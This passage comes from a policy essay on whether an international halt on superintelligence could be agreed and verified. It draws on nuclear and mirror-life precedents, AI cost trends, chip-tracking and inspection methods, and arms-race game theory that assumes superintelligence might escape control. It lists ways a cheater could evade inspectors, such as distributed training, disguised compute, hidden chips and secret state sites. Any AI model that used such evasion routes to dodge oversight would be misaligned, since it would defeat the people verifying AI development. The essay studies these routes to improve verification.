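On March 21, 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and he feared there might be as many as 25 later in the 1970s (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Sixty-three years later, the world has still not reached ten. The nine nuclear powers are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, according to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks arsenals.

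Kennedy was describing what would happen if diplomacy failed, but it partly succeeded. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 brought inspections. Suppliers restricted the sale of equipment for making bomb material, and the United States promised to defend allies who might otherwise have wanted a bomb. Countries sometimes used force, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, while North Korea joined, cheated and left. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

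Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned (*Paths Untaken*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). If his count includes today's nine nuclear powers, between 71% and 76% of the programmes were in countries that have no nuclear weapons today. Some of those governments only considered a programme, which is much easier to give up than one that already has a working reactor.

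Borretti thinks the case for calling nuclear proliferation inevitable was once much stronger than the case for superintelligence is now. Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb, and even a country as poor as North Korea eventually built one, whereas only America and China are in the AI race. He is right about the present cost, but AI systems of a given ability, unlike bombs, have become several times cheaper to build every year.

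The bigger problem with this precedent, for anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence entirely, is that nobody held back from building the first atomic bomb. The United States built it in about three years, largely because it feared Germany would get there first, and used it within a month of the first test. Later restrictions mostly bound countries that didn't yet have the bomb.

It is also under strain. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year before. According to DW, SIPRI's researchers see more governments relying on nuclear weapons for their defence again. They name Finland and Sweden, whose policies have changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine and both countries joined NATO. Neither is building a bomb, but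 Sweden once wanted one, and an ally's protection is a large part of why a country can do without its own.

### Mirror-image bacteria

All the technologies discussed so far already worked, at least in animals. Mirror life is a rare case of people trying to stop a technology before it exists.

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that immune systems would probably not recognise such a bacterium properly, that the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it, and that it could still grow on nutrients that have no handedness. It might then spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections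 in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

The 38 authors, some of whom had long hoped to make mirror bacteria, concluded that nobody should, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They asked funders not to support such work. They also wanted to stop anyone producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring who buys the chemical building blocks. They proposed no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which may make good medicines.

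The response was quick. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a call for restraint after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium and that several American funders said they would not pay for the work. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened an international group, including several Chinese scientists, that is preparing recommendations (*Mirror Life Policy Working Group*).

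Scientists had warned of the danger in 1992, but that warning alone did not prevent funding for the work. In 2019, as Ireland recounts, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related projects. The 2024 paper came with a 300-page technical report and the names of people who had changed their own plans, which probably did more to persuade the field than another general warning would have.

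Most of this restraint is still voluntary. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life. Restrictions on less direct work are harder to agree on. Fady opposes making a mirror ribosome, the machine a mirror cell would need to build its proteins, while others want one for manufacturing drugs. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe found that many scientists and officials thought self-regulation might be enough until she took them through scenarios in which it failed.

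Progress in related research makes the ban harder to keep. Chemists are making longer mirror molecules for medicine, and biologists are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from scratch. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that somebody could eventually combine the two to make a mirror cell. This is the process behind Bostrom's completion conjecture, at work here even though almost nobody wants mirror life. No group is known to be trying to do this, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, still puts the technology ten to 30 years away. So researchers have given up very little in two years of restraint, and it is too early to call that restraint a success.

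Mirror life also differs from AI in what scientists had to give up. In its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the WHO finds that creating mirror life would have few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, and notes that chemists can probably make enough mirror molecules without any bacteria. A researcher who drops the project can move to a related one, while a frontier lab that dropped superintelligence would have to justify the decision to its investors.

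### Two collections of abandoned technologies

Well-known cases are a small sample, and people pick them to make a point. Maas has tried to collect more, and said in a LessWrong comment that his list had about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more work. The list includes technologies that people delayed as well as ones they abandoned.

Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radioactive powder for poisoning an enemy's territory. Treaties ended the American programme to control the weather over Vietnam.

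Other cases have little to do with caution. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody thought of it. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas says electric cars lost to petrol cars in America because petrol seemed more masculine and suited touring, but poor batteries must have been a major reason too. He also includes the decision by DARPA, the American defence research agency, to drop a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" in the early 1990s. Such machines exist thirty years later, so the decision is at most an example of delay.

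AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, used a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones for case studies. Jeffrey Heninger completed three of these studies. The figures below come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

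| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974, when scientists proposed it |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | 1964 in the US, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany |
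| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for COVID-19 | 1974 |

Geoengineering is the best counterexample to the idea that useful technologies always get built. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might cost only $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which many governments could afford alone. Yet climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments, and opponents then cite the lack of experiments as a reason not to go ahead. But a norm that depends on a few respected scientists can disappear quickly. Research on geoengineering was taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

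Rick Korzekwa summarized the lessons, some of which he calls very speculative, in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). He thinks social norms matter most, especially when regulations back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator might have gone out of business. He also points to regulators' incentives, since they are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well. And when people build less of a technology, they learn less about building it cheaply. In the United States, safety rules raised the cost of nuclear plants about tenfold, and the industry then built too few to learn how to bring the cost back down.

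His own main doubt is that those who held back might not have received much of the money themselves. Faster vaccines would have been worth trillions to the world, but Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling them two months sooner. No country could keep the benefits of a cooler planet to itself. In AI, a few companies expect to collect a large part of the gains, so the trillions forgone in these cases are weaker evidence than they seem that people would hold back from AI.

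The project's definition also covers only cases where the harm would fall on others, so it leaves out restraint for one's own safety, which ought to be the easiest kind. Anyone who believed they were in Grace's suicide race would need no altruism to stop. The three cases are more relevant to developers and governments that don't believe they are in such a race and would have to hold back because other people believe it.

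#### How memory and selection distort the record

Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget past examples. Cancelled weapons get much less attention than new ones, which stay in the news for decades. When people do remember a cancelled project, they often assume that it would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could. Other decisions to hold back left no public record.

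This bias could be large. Suppose people seriously feared 40 technologies, built 30 and held back from the other ten. If everyone remembers all 30 that were built but only four of the ten that weren't, restraint will seem to have worked in four cases out of 34, or 12%, when it actually worked in ten out of 40, or 25%.

But the collections have the opposite bias, because the researchers looked for cases of restraint. Nobody has made a matching list of dangerous technologies that people feared and built anyway. If there were 160 of those, Maas's 160 cases would be half of the total, and if there were 1,600, they would be 9%. The collections are enough to refute the claim that people always build what is useful, but not to estimate how often people hold back. A government that wants odds for superintelligence will have to look at what the cases of successful restraint had in common.

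### What favoured restraint

Five conditions come up repeatedly, though none is strictly necessary. The scores for superintelligence in the last column are judgements about the end of 2026.

| Condition | Where it helped | Where it was missing | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium or plutonium | Gene-edited babies | Met, but weakening |
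| Visible activity | Nuclear power, since nobody can hide a power station | Soviet biological weapons | Partly met |
| Weak demand | Human cloning | Nuclear weapons | Not met |
| Shared fear | Mirror bacteria | The race for the first atomic bomb | Partly met |
| Available substitutes | Mirror bacteria, since chemists can make the molecules | North Korea, which trusted no ally to protect it | Partly met |

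A few companies train the most capable models, and they buy advanced chips from a handful of factories. This makes AI development about as easy to restrict as uranium was, but restricting it will get harder as training gets cheaper.

It is less clear whether AI development can be detected. Korzekwa points out that people notice early when someone starts building a nuclear plant, but that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. Research on better algorithms is even harder to detect. How much inspectors could find out depends on their technical methods, which may improve.

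Demand makes superintelligence very hard to hold back, because companies expect enormous profits from it and governments expect military power. Maas adds that people have found it easier to drop a technology when development was long, the payoff was uncertain and the intermediate steps made no money. A half-finished mirror bacterium is worth little, but each better AI model is a product whose sales help pay for the next one.

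Many people fear superintelligence, but those who would have to act on that fear do not yet share it. Many lab employees and some lab chief executives say the technology might kill everyone, while President Trump talks about winning the AI race. By contrast, people who had wanted to create mirror bacteria said publicly that they had been wrong, and there was little money to be made by ignoring them.

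Superintelligence has partial substitutes. If narrower AI can find new drugs and prove theorems, a patient or a mathematician may not need superintelligence. For a general who fears that an enemy will build superintelligence, the only substitute is a reliable agreement that neither side will.

Demand matters more than the other factors, so it would be wrong to count them equally and conclude that the case of superintelligence is evenly balanced. People held back without good inspection or a binding treaty when demand was weak. Where demand was strong and one country could keep the benefits, as with nuclear weapons, restraint required treaties, inspectors, alliances and occasional bombing, and nine countries have them anyway.

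### Worthless technologies and temporary bans

A sceptic can say that people mostly gave up technologies they didn't need, and that is a fair description of much of Maas's list. An army with hydrogen bombs loses little by giving up death dust, and a ten-gigaton bomb would have been too big for almost any purpose.

Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, were useful and profitable, but governments still agreed in 1987 to phase them out. Manufacturers could switch to substitutes, though, and governments acted only after scientists had found the damage. Nuclear power was valuable too, and Borretti cites it as proof that rich societies will regulate away almost anything. He goes too far when he calls it effectively illegal everywhere, since France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants and China is building more of them quickly. Countries that refused nuclear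 power went without cheaper or cleaner electricity, but they didn't give their neighbours a decisive military advantage.

Sceptics can also argue that bans only delay technologies. Biologists resumed their experiments after Asilomar, Japan took up guns again, and DARPA's thinking machines eventually arrived. Clancy, who writes about the economics of innovation, gives a general reason to expect this. There may be a vast range of possible technologies, but if only a few are useful, inventors may reach those few by many routes. Banning one route would then only delay the inventors.

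Yet people often wanted time. The biologists at Asilomar needed months to work out precautions, and they got them. Kennedy feared that the number of nuclear powers would grow by six in seven years. It has grown by five in the 63 years since, which gave governments decades to build hotlines, inspections and early-warning systems. That record is somewhat encouraging for anyone who thinks safety researchers need ten more years.

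This history is less encouraging for a permanent ban, because a ban on superintelligence may leave less room for failure. Korzekwa notes that the danger from most earlier technologies grew with how much of them people built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. With AI, one powerful system might endanger the whole world. Nuclear non-proliferation is considered a success even though nine countries have nuclear weapons, but if the first superintelligence is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a ban would fail if anyone built even one.

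## Could a halt be verified without global surveillance?

If one hidden project could defeat a ban, inspectors would have to find it before it finished. They might need the global surveillance OpenAI described in 2023, depending on how much equipment such a project requires and how quickly that amount falls as AI development becomes more efficient.

### Two costs that move in opposite directions

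In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for an OpenAI model to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

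Staying at the frontier is getting more expensive. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks what goes into AI. A dollar buys about 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, so training costs should grow about 3.4 times a year (5 ÷ 1.49), close to the 3.5 times that Epoch reports. The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. That figure counts only the share of the hardware's cost used up by the run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a company needs $38 billion up front for its own one-gigawatt data centre.

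If these trends last three more years, the successor to today's $500 million frontier run will cost about $21 billion. Matching today's model will cost only about $5.5 million, using the 4.5-fold yearly fall that the DeepMind researchers' estimates imply. The falling cost is the threat to a ban, because the forbidden capability stays fixed while chips and methods improve.

If a forbidden capability costs $1 billion to build when a ban is signed in January 2027, and that cost falls 13-fold a year, it will reach $1 million in about 2.7 years (log 1,000 / log 13). By the autumn of 2029, the ban would have to stop anyone with $1 million from building it. Other estimates of how fast the cost falls give more time.

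| Yearly fall in cost | What it measures | Time from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Running a model to a given benchmark score, on average | 2.7 years |
| 4.7-fold | The same, two years after a model first reached the score | 4.5 years |
| 5- to 10-fold | Running a model to a given score, in another study | 3.0 to 4.3 years |
| 4.5-fold | Training, from gains in hardware and algorithms | 4.6 years |

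The other study in the table is *The Price of Progress* (2025). It also cites work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another, so the measured rate of decline depends a good deal on the test.

The 13-fold figure is a poor guide to training costs, because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running a finished model. Labs often make a cheap model by training it on the answers of an expensive one, called distillation, but they need the expensive model first. Roodman and Bye also suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before its competitors catch up. The price then drops, even if training has not become cheaper.

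All these estimates also describe abilities that somebody has already achieved. A follower knows that the ability is possible, has some idea how to achieve it, and can often learn from the leader's model. If a ban worked, nobody would have built superintelligence first, so its cost would probably fall more slowly than the costs in the table. It may also start much higher than $1 billion. If it started at $1 trillion, it would take 5.4 years to fall to $1 million at the fastest of these average rates and 9.2 years at the training rate.

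### Who can train at the frontier

Borretti counted two frontier companies. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Another way to count is by the size of training runs. In December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped Our World in Data's list at about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations, and OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google accounted for the seven largest runs. The list has no figure for about half of the notable models, including many of the newest. Anthropic should be added because its Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models that month, which makes five companies, all American.

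The largest training runs are hard to hide. Greg Brockman said in an interview, quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, that Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, which is about right for that generation, 100,000 of them would finish the run in 109 days. A warehouse with 1,000 chips would need 30 years. So at present, finding a project of that size doesn't require searching flats and garages.

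Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, though. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap could be larger, because labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January, and six to seven months in hacking ability.

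Besides the five leaders, Moonshot, Amazon, the Chinese lab Z.ai and probably several others are within about half a year of the frontier. An inspectorate could manage the resulting total of a dozen or so organisations. But a halt that covered only the five leaders might lose its effect within months, unless the followers rely on the leaders for methods and training data, in which case they would slow down too.

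Epoch AI found in 2025 that open-weight models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. The owner of such a card can run the model but can't train a better one, so downloading these models doesn't give anyone a superintelligence. If somebody did build a superintelligence and publish its weights, however, a government would have to watch everyone with a suitable computer. OpenAI's remark about surveillance fits that situation much better than the period before such a release, which is when a ban would have to work.

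### From the chip factory to the power line

Inspectors can start with the factories that make advanced chips, well before the chips reach AI labs. These factories print a chip's finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines for it. Each machine costs well over $100 million, takes several cargo planes to move and depends on ASML's engineers for maintenance. Anyone building a hidden factory would have to obtain a machine without ASML noticing or invent their own.

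The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Almost all of the fast memory in these chips comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and memory now accounts for 63% of an AI chip's component cost. An inspector could compare the memory sold with the finished chips and notice if many were missing. An agreement could also require factories to give every chip a serial number and report each buyer to a registry.

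Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest smugglers took $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, despite American export controls. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 100,000 chips, as many as OpenAI used for Astra, though the smuggled chips may be from an older generation. A registry that lost track of that many chips couldn't support a halt on its own.

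China can also make AI chips itself, without ASML's newest machines. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in the United States. Colossus 2 is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s (an older Nvidia chip used as a unit of computing capacity), so Horinger is equivalent to about 105,000. If each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, Horinger could repeat the Astra run in under nine months. Withholding chips and machines from China would slow it down a good deal, but only inspectors inside Chinese data centres could confirm a halt.

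The buildings themselves are easier to find. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and uses as much electricity as roughly a million American homes. Satellites can see the construction, and the power company knows who is buying the electricity. A run on 100,000 chips would need perhaps 150 to 200 megawatts, which is still conspicuous, but a thousand chips need no more power than a factory. Energy records are therefore good for finding large sites but nearly useless for finding small ones, and they don't show what a site is computing.

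### Checking what the chips are doing

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examine the available checks in detail. Scher and Thiergart work at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute. Most of Baker's group work at RAND, but OpenAI's 2023 post acknowledges one of them, Miles Brundage. Both teams assume that the cheater would be a well-funded, skilled government.

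According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must check that each known data centre does what its owner declares, and make sure that nobody has an undeclared data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Baker's team interviewed 18 experts and considered only rules for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

#### Finding the chips

Physical inspection is the simplest check. Inspectors visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to see that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately in any country that lets inspectors in. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because a hidden building may be hard to find and many small sites can increasingly work together as one.

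A chip could also report its own location. A signal in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if a chip answers a server's message within two thousandths of a second, it must be within 200 kilometres of that server. The owner can delay the answer but can't speed up the signal, so the chip can't appear closer than it is. Several servers in different places can narrow the location further. But each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device and move the chip. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to need new chips, or an added processor, with better protection against tampering.

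#### Accounting for their time

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the owner for a ledger of everything the chips have done. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and 90 days have passed, the ledger should account for 900,000 chip-days. Inspectors pick some entries and rerun the work they describe. If 5% of the entries are false and inspectors check 60 at random, the chance of picking no false ones is 0.95^60, or about 5%.

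That calculation holds only if a false entry fails the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data made to fool such tests as an open research problem. For the re-runs, the inspectors also need a computer that both countries trust to keep commercial and military secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

Meters and sensors offer a partial alternative. A power meter can show how hard the chips are working, which helps reveal computing time missing from the ledger. It is much less reliable for distinguishing forbidden training from permitted work, because an operator who knows what inspectors look for can add useless calculations to disguise the pattern. Scher and Thiergart think the method might be feasible if inspectors could also see the code temporarily.

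Network taps monitor the data passing between chips. A related idea, which Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising, is to limit how much data can pass. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to everything outside. During training, groups of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, one set of corrections might be two terabytes, which would take more than two days to send over a connection carrying 10 megabytes a second. A training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. Yet the same connection could carry about two million words a second, so customers could still get answers from an existing model. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not read any code.

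#### Asking the people

Large training projects also need staff, who could report a violation. If each of 200 people who knew about a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 people it would be 18%. But a government can choose loyal people and threaten their families, so the chances of reporting aren't independent. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and still went on for about 17 years.

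Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as ready to use, and Scher and Thiergart expect both these programmes and interviews to work well. But as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people may know enough about a project to report it. Scher and Thiergart suggest also training AI systems to refuse work that would violate an agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. It would also work only if a government that was cheating left the refusal training in place.

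#### How ready the checks are

| Check | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, counts and cameras | Could begin at once | The host country must grant access |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready | A government can use few people and choose loyal ones |
| Interviews and intelligence work | Governments already do both | People lie, and spies are hard for a third party to check |
| Chips that report their location | Needs more secure hardware | Someone may extract the secret key |
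| Network taps | Needs research and new devices | A state may tamper with them |
| Power sensors and re-running work | Needs research and a trusted computer | An operator can disguise the work |

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three technical and three based on people, and think a full version of each could confirm compliance independently. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until research progresses substantially. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they studied need years of research. In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one tamper-proof device for supervising chips in less than two years, then attach it to existing hardware. Eight months later, Baker and colleagues still listed suitable network taps as something to design or identify.

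Both teams are still fairly optimistic. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often replace technology, since an inspector who can walk around a data centre needs fewer advanced sensors. On that view, two governments that wanted a halt badly enough could start verifying it now, through many inspections and with some loss of privacy for the companies. Governments that refused to let foreign inspectors into their data centres would have to wait for the technology to be developed.

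### The limits in the draft treaty

The draft treaty from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, which is about a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4 and less than a nine-hundredth of the number for Astra. It would also ban further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 operations, since a lab could otherwise greatly improve a permitted model. Developers could do training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations only under supervision.

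The treaty would require owners to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a registered, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars. Inspectors could visit these sites and watch them continuously, and member countries could call for an inspection of a suspicious place elsewhere. The treaty would also rely on national intelligence agencies and protect whistleblowers.

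An owner with slightly too few chips to register couldn't easily break the main limit of 10^24 operations alone. If 16 H100s each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would take about five years to reach it. The equipment would draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home car chargers, and no electricity company would notice it.

The low limit makes registered sites much harder to supervise. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in about three days. Its owner could therefore hide a forbidden run in a little over 3% of the chip time available over 90 days, so inspectors would have to account for nearly 97% of it. If the limit were the size of GPT-4's run, inspectors could leave more than half of the time unexplained and still rule out a violation that quarter, though a cheat could spread the work over several quarters. At such a site, inspectors would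 do better to limit the connections between chips than to rely on a ledger.

The limit is low because the drafters don't want to find out by experiment how much compute a dangerous system needs. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors may be able to prove that a run stayed below a limit without knowing whether that limit was safe. A lower limit leaves more room for mistakes, but it also covers many harmless projects. A university with 20 good chips, for example, would have to hand them over to a supervised centre.

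### Ways around a limit on compute

#### Better algorithms

A limit on operations becomes less effective as researchers learn to do more with each one. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, as the DeepMind researchers estimate, a legal run of 10^24 operations could produce a model like Astra in about 6.2 years (3^6.2 is roughly 940). The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests a rate that would shorten this to 20 months. A commenter there replied that falling costs on benchmarks overstate the progress in algorithms.

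To counter this, the treaty would ban research that would bring superintelligence closer. If this halved the pace of improvement, the 6.2 years would become about 12.5. The limit on training might also slow the research, because some methods only show their benefits in large experiments. The inspectors could also lower the limit every few years, but then they would have to supervise smaller and smaller groups of chips and, after enough reductions, home computers, as OpenAI feared.

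A ban on research would give inspectors more time, but it would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, which can be counted. Inspectors could interview scientists at known labs and read what companies publish, but they couldn't easily stop a mathematician from working out a better training method on paper and telling nobody.

#### Distributed training

A violator could spread one training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a site that might look too small to matter. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as OpenAI used for Astra. Distant sites exchange data slowly, which usually makes this difficult, but researchers are finding ways to exchange less. If a new method needed only a hundredth of the data, the two-day exchange in the earlier example would take half an hour.

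Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. That would mean inspecting many more sites at considerable expense, though a 5,000-chip site still needs a building, several megawatts of power and a staff. The connection limits would also have to be strict enough to defeat the best workaround anyone had found, which inspectors might not know about.

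#### Chips already sold

A registry that began recording chips at the factory today would miss every chip already in use. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued and every new chip were registered, then after one year the unregistered chips would make up 40% of all the AI computing power ever sold, and 16% after two years.

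However, an agreement to halt AI would probably also reduce chip production, so old chips would remain a large share of the total for much longer. Inspectors would have to find them through sales records, visits and perhaps a programme to buy them back. Chips wear out, and a cheat with no legal source of spare parts would lose some every year. But 100,000 missing chips could be used to do a lot of damage in the first few months, so the risk from hidden chips would be greatest in the early years of a halt.

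#### State secrecy

Unlike a company, a government can hide computers in a military base, supply them from its own power station and imprison anyone who talks. It can also underreport its chips when the agreement begins, before anyone has a reliable count. Inspectors could check its declaration against intelligence reports and records from ASML, TSMC and the memory makers, but the suppliers' records would be weakest for chips the country made itself.

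The United States would have to accept the same scrutiny. If its intelligence agencies could keep unregistered data centres for national security, China would want the same exception, and the halt wouldn't cover the two governments best able to break it. Technical devices might make inspection easier to accept, because they could confirm that a machine wasn't training a large model while keeping its actual work secret. However, these devices still need the most work.

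### How it compares with nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency supervises roughly 1,300 facilities, and ordinary people hardly ever meet its inspectors. The inspectors measure nuclear material, compare it with the operator's records, seal containers and install cameras. In countries that have accepted stronger rules, they can also ask to enter undeclared places at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium.

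AI inspectors would have a great advantage over nuclear inspectors, because many countries can mine uranium but very few can make advanced chips. They would also have a serious disadvantage, because banned training leaves no trace comparable to radioactive dust. The same chips can train a banned model or answer customers' questions. To tell which they are doing, an inspector has to learn something about the software, which may be the company's most valuable secret.

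Verification would also have to be faster than it is for nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to notice within about a month if someone diverts enough separated plutonium for a bomb. That would be too slow for AI data centres if 10,000 chips can exceed the treaty's limit in three days, so they would need continuous monitoring. Monthly checks would be adequate for a training run the size of Astra's, since the same chips would need more than seven years to complete it.

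How intrusive verification would be depends heavily on the rule being enforced. To enforce a limit near today's frontier, inspectors would visit large data centres and chip factories, probably fewer sites than the International Atomic Energy Agency covers. Enforcing the draft treaty would go well beyond nuclear inspection, because it would involve thousands of universities, hospitals and ordinary companies that own a few dozen AI chips. Neither rule would require reading private messages or searching homes.

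Both would still give the inspectors power that someone could abuse. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate information in a few hands. They are particularly wary of devices that can switch chips off as well as monitor them, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They would also limit verification to large-scale computing.

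The treaty's ban on research comes closest to requiring the global surveillance that OpenAI described. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks material and equipment, and physicists can think about bombs without breaking its rules, whereas an AI researcher could violate the treaty by testing an idea on a small computer. Inspectors could enforce the ban fairly well at a dozen known labs by interviewing staff and stopping large experiments, but enforcing it everywhere would require monitoring individual people.

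## Would rival companies and countries stop too?

Inspectors can check whether a rival is keeping an agreement, but the rival has to sign it first. Many people think competition will prevent rivals from signing. Amodei wrote in January that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Whether he is right depends on what each side wants most and how much it fears its own AI.

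### Two games

The simplest arms race Grace describes is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose a country scores 4 if it builds superintelligence alone, 3 if nobody builds it, 1 if both countries race and 0 if only its rival builds it. The table shows the scores of the country whose choices are listed in the rows.

| | The rival races | The rival holds back |
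|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 1 | 4 |
| **Hold back** | 0 | 3 |

Each country scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1 instead of the 3 they would have scored if both had stopped. Promising to stop doesn't help, because each country would still gain by breaking its promise.

These scores assume that whoever builds superintelligence keeps control of it. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that it escapes, whether one country races or both do, and that everyone then scores −10. Racing alone now scores 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 on average. The other scores change in the same way, except those for neither country racing, which stay the same.

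| | The rival races | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Hold back** | −2 | 3 |

This is an assurance game, like Grace's race with a 50% chance of disaster. Each country does best to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. With the scores used here, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the chance of losing control exceeds about 7%.

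The more dangerous the two sides think superintelligence is, the less they need to trust each other. If both put the chance of losing control at 10%, each should hold back only if it thinks the other is less than 31% likely to race. If they put it at 20%, that threshold rises to 69%. So persuading two governments that the danger is real may do as much for an agreement as persuading them to trust each other.

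Both governments have to be persuaded of the danger, though. If one sees no danger and races, the other does better by racing too, even if it is frightened (a payoff of −1.2 rather than −2).

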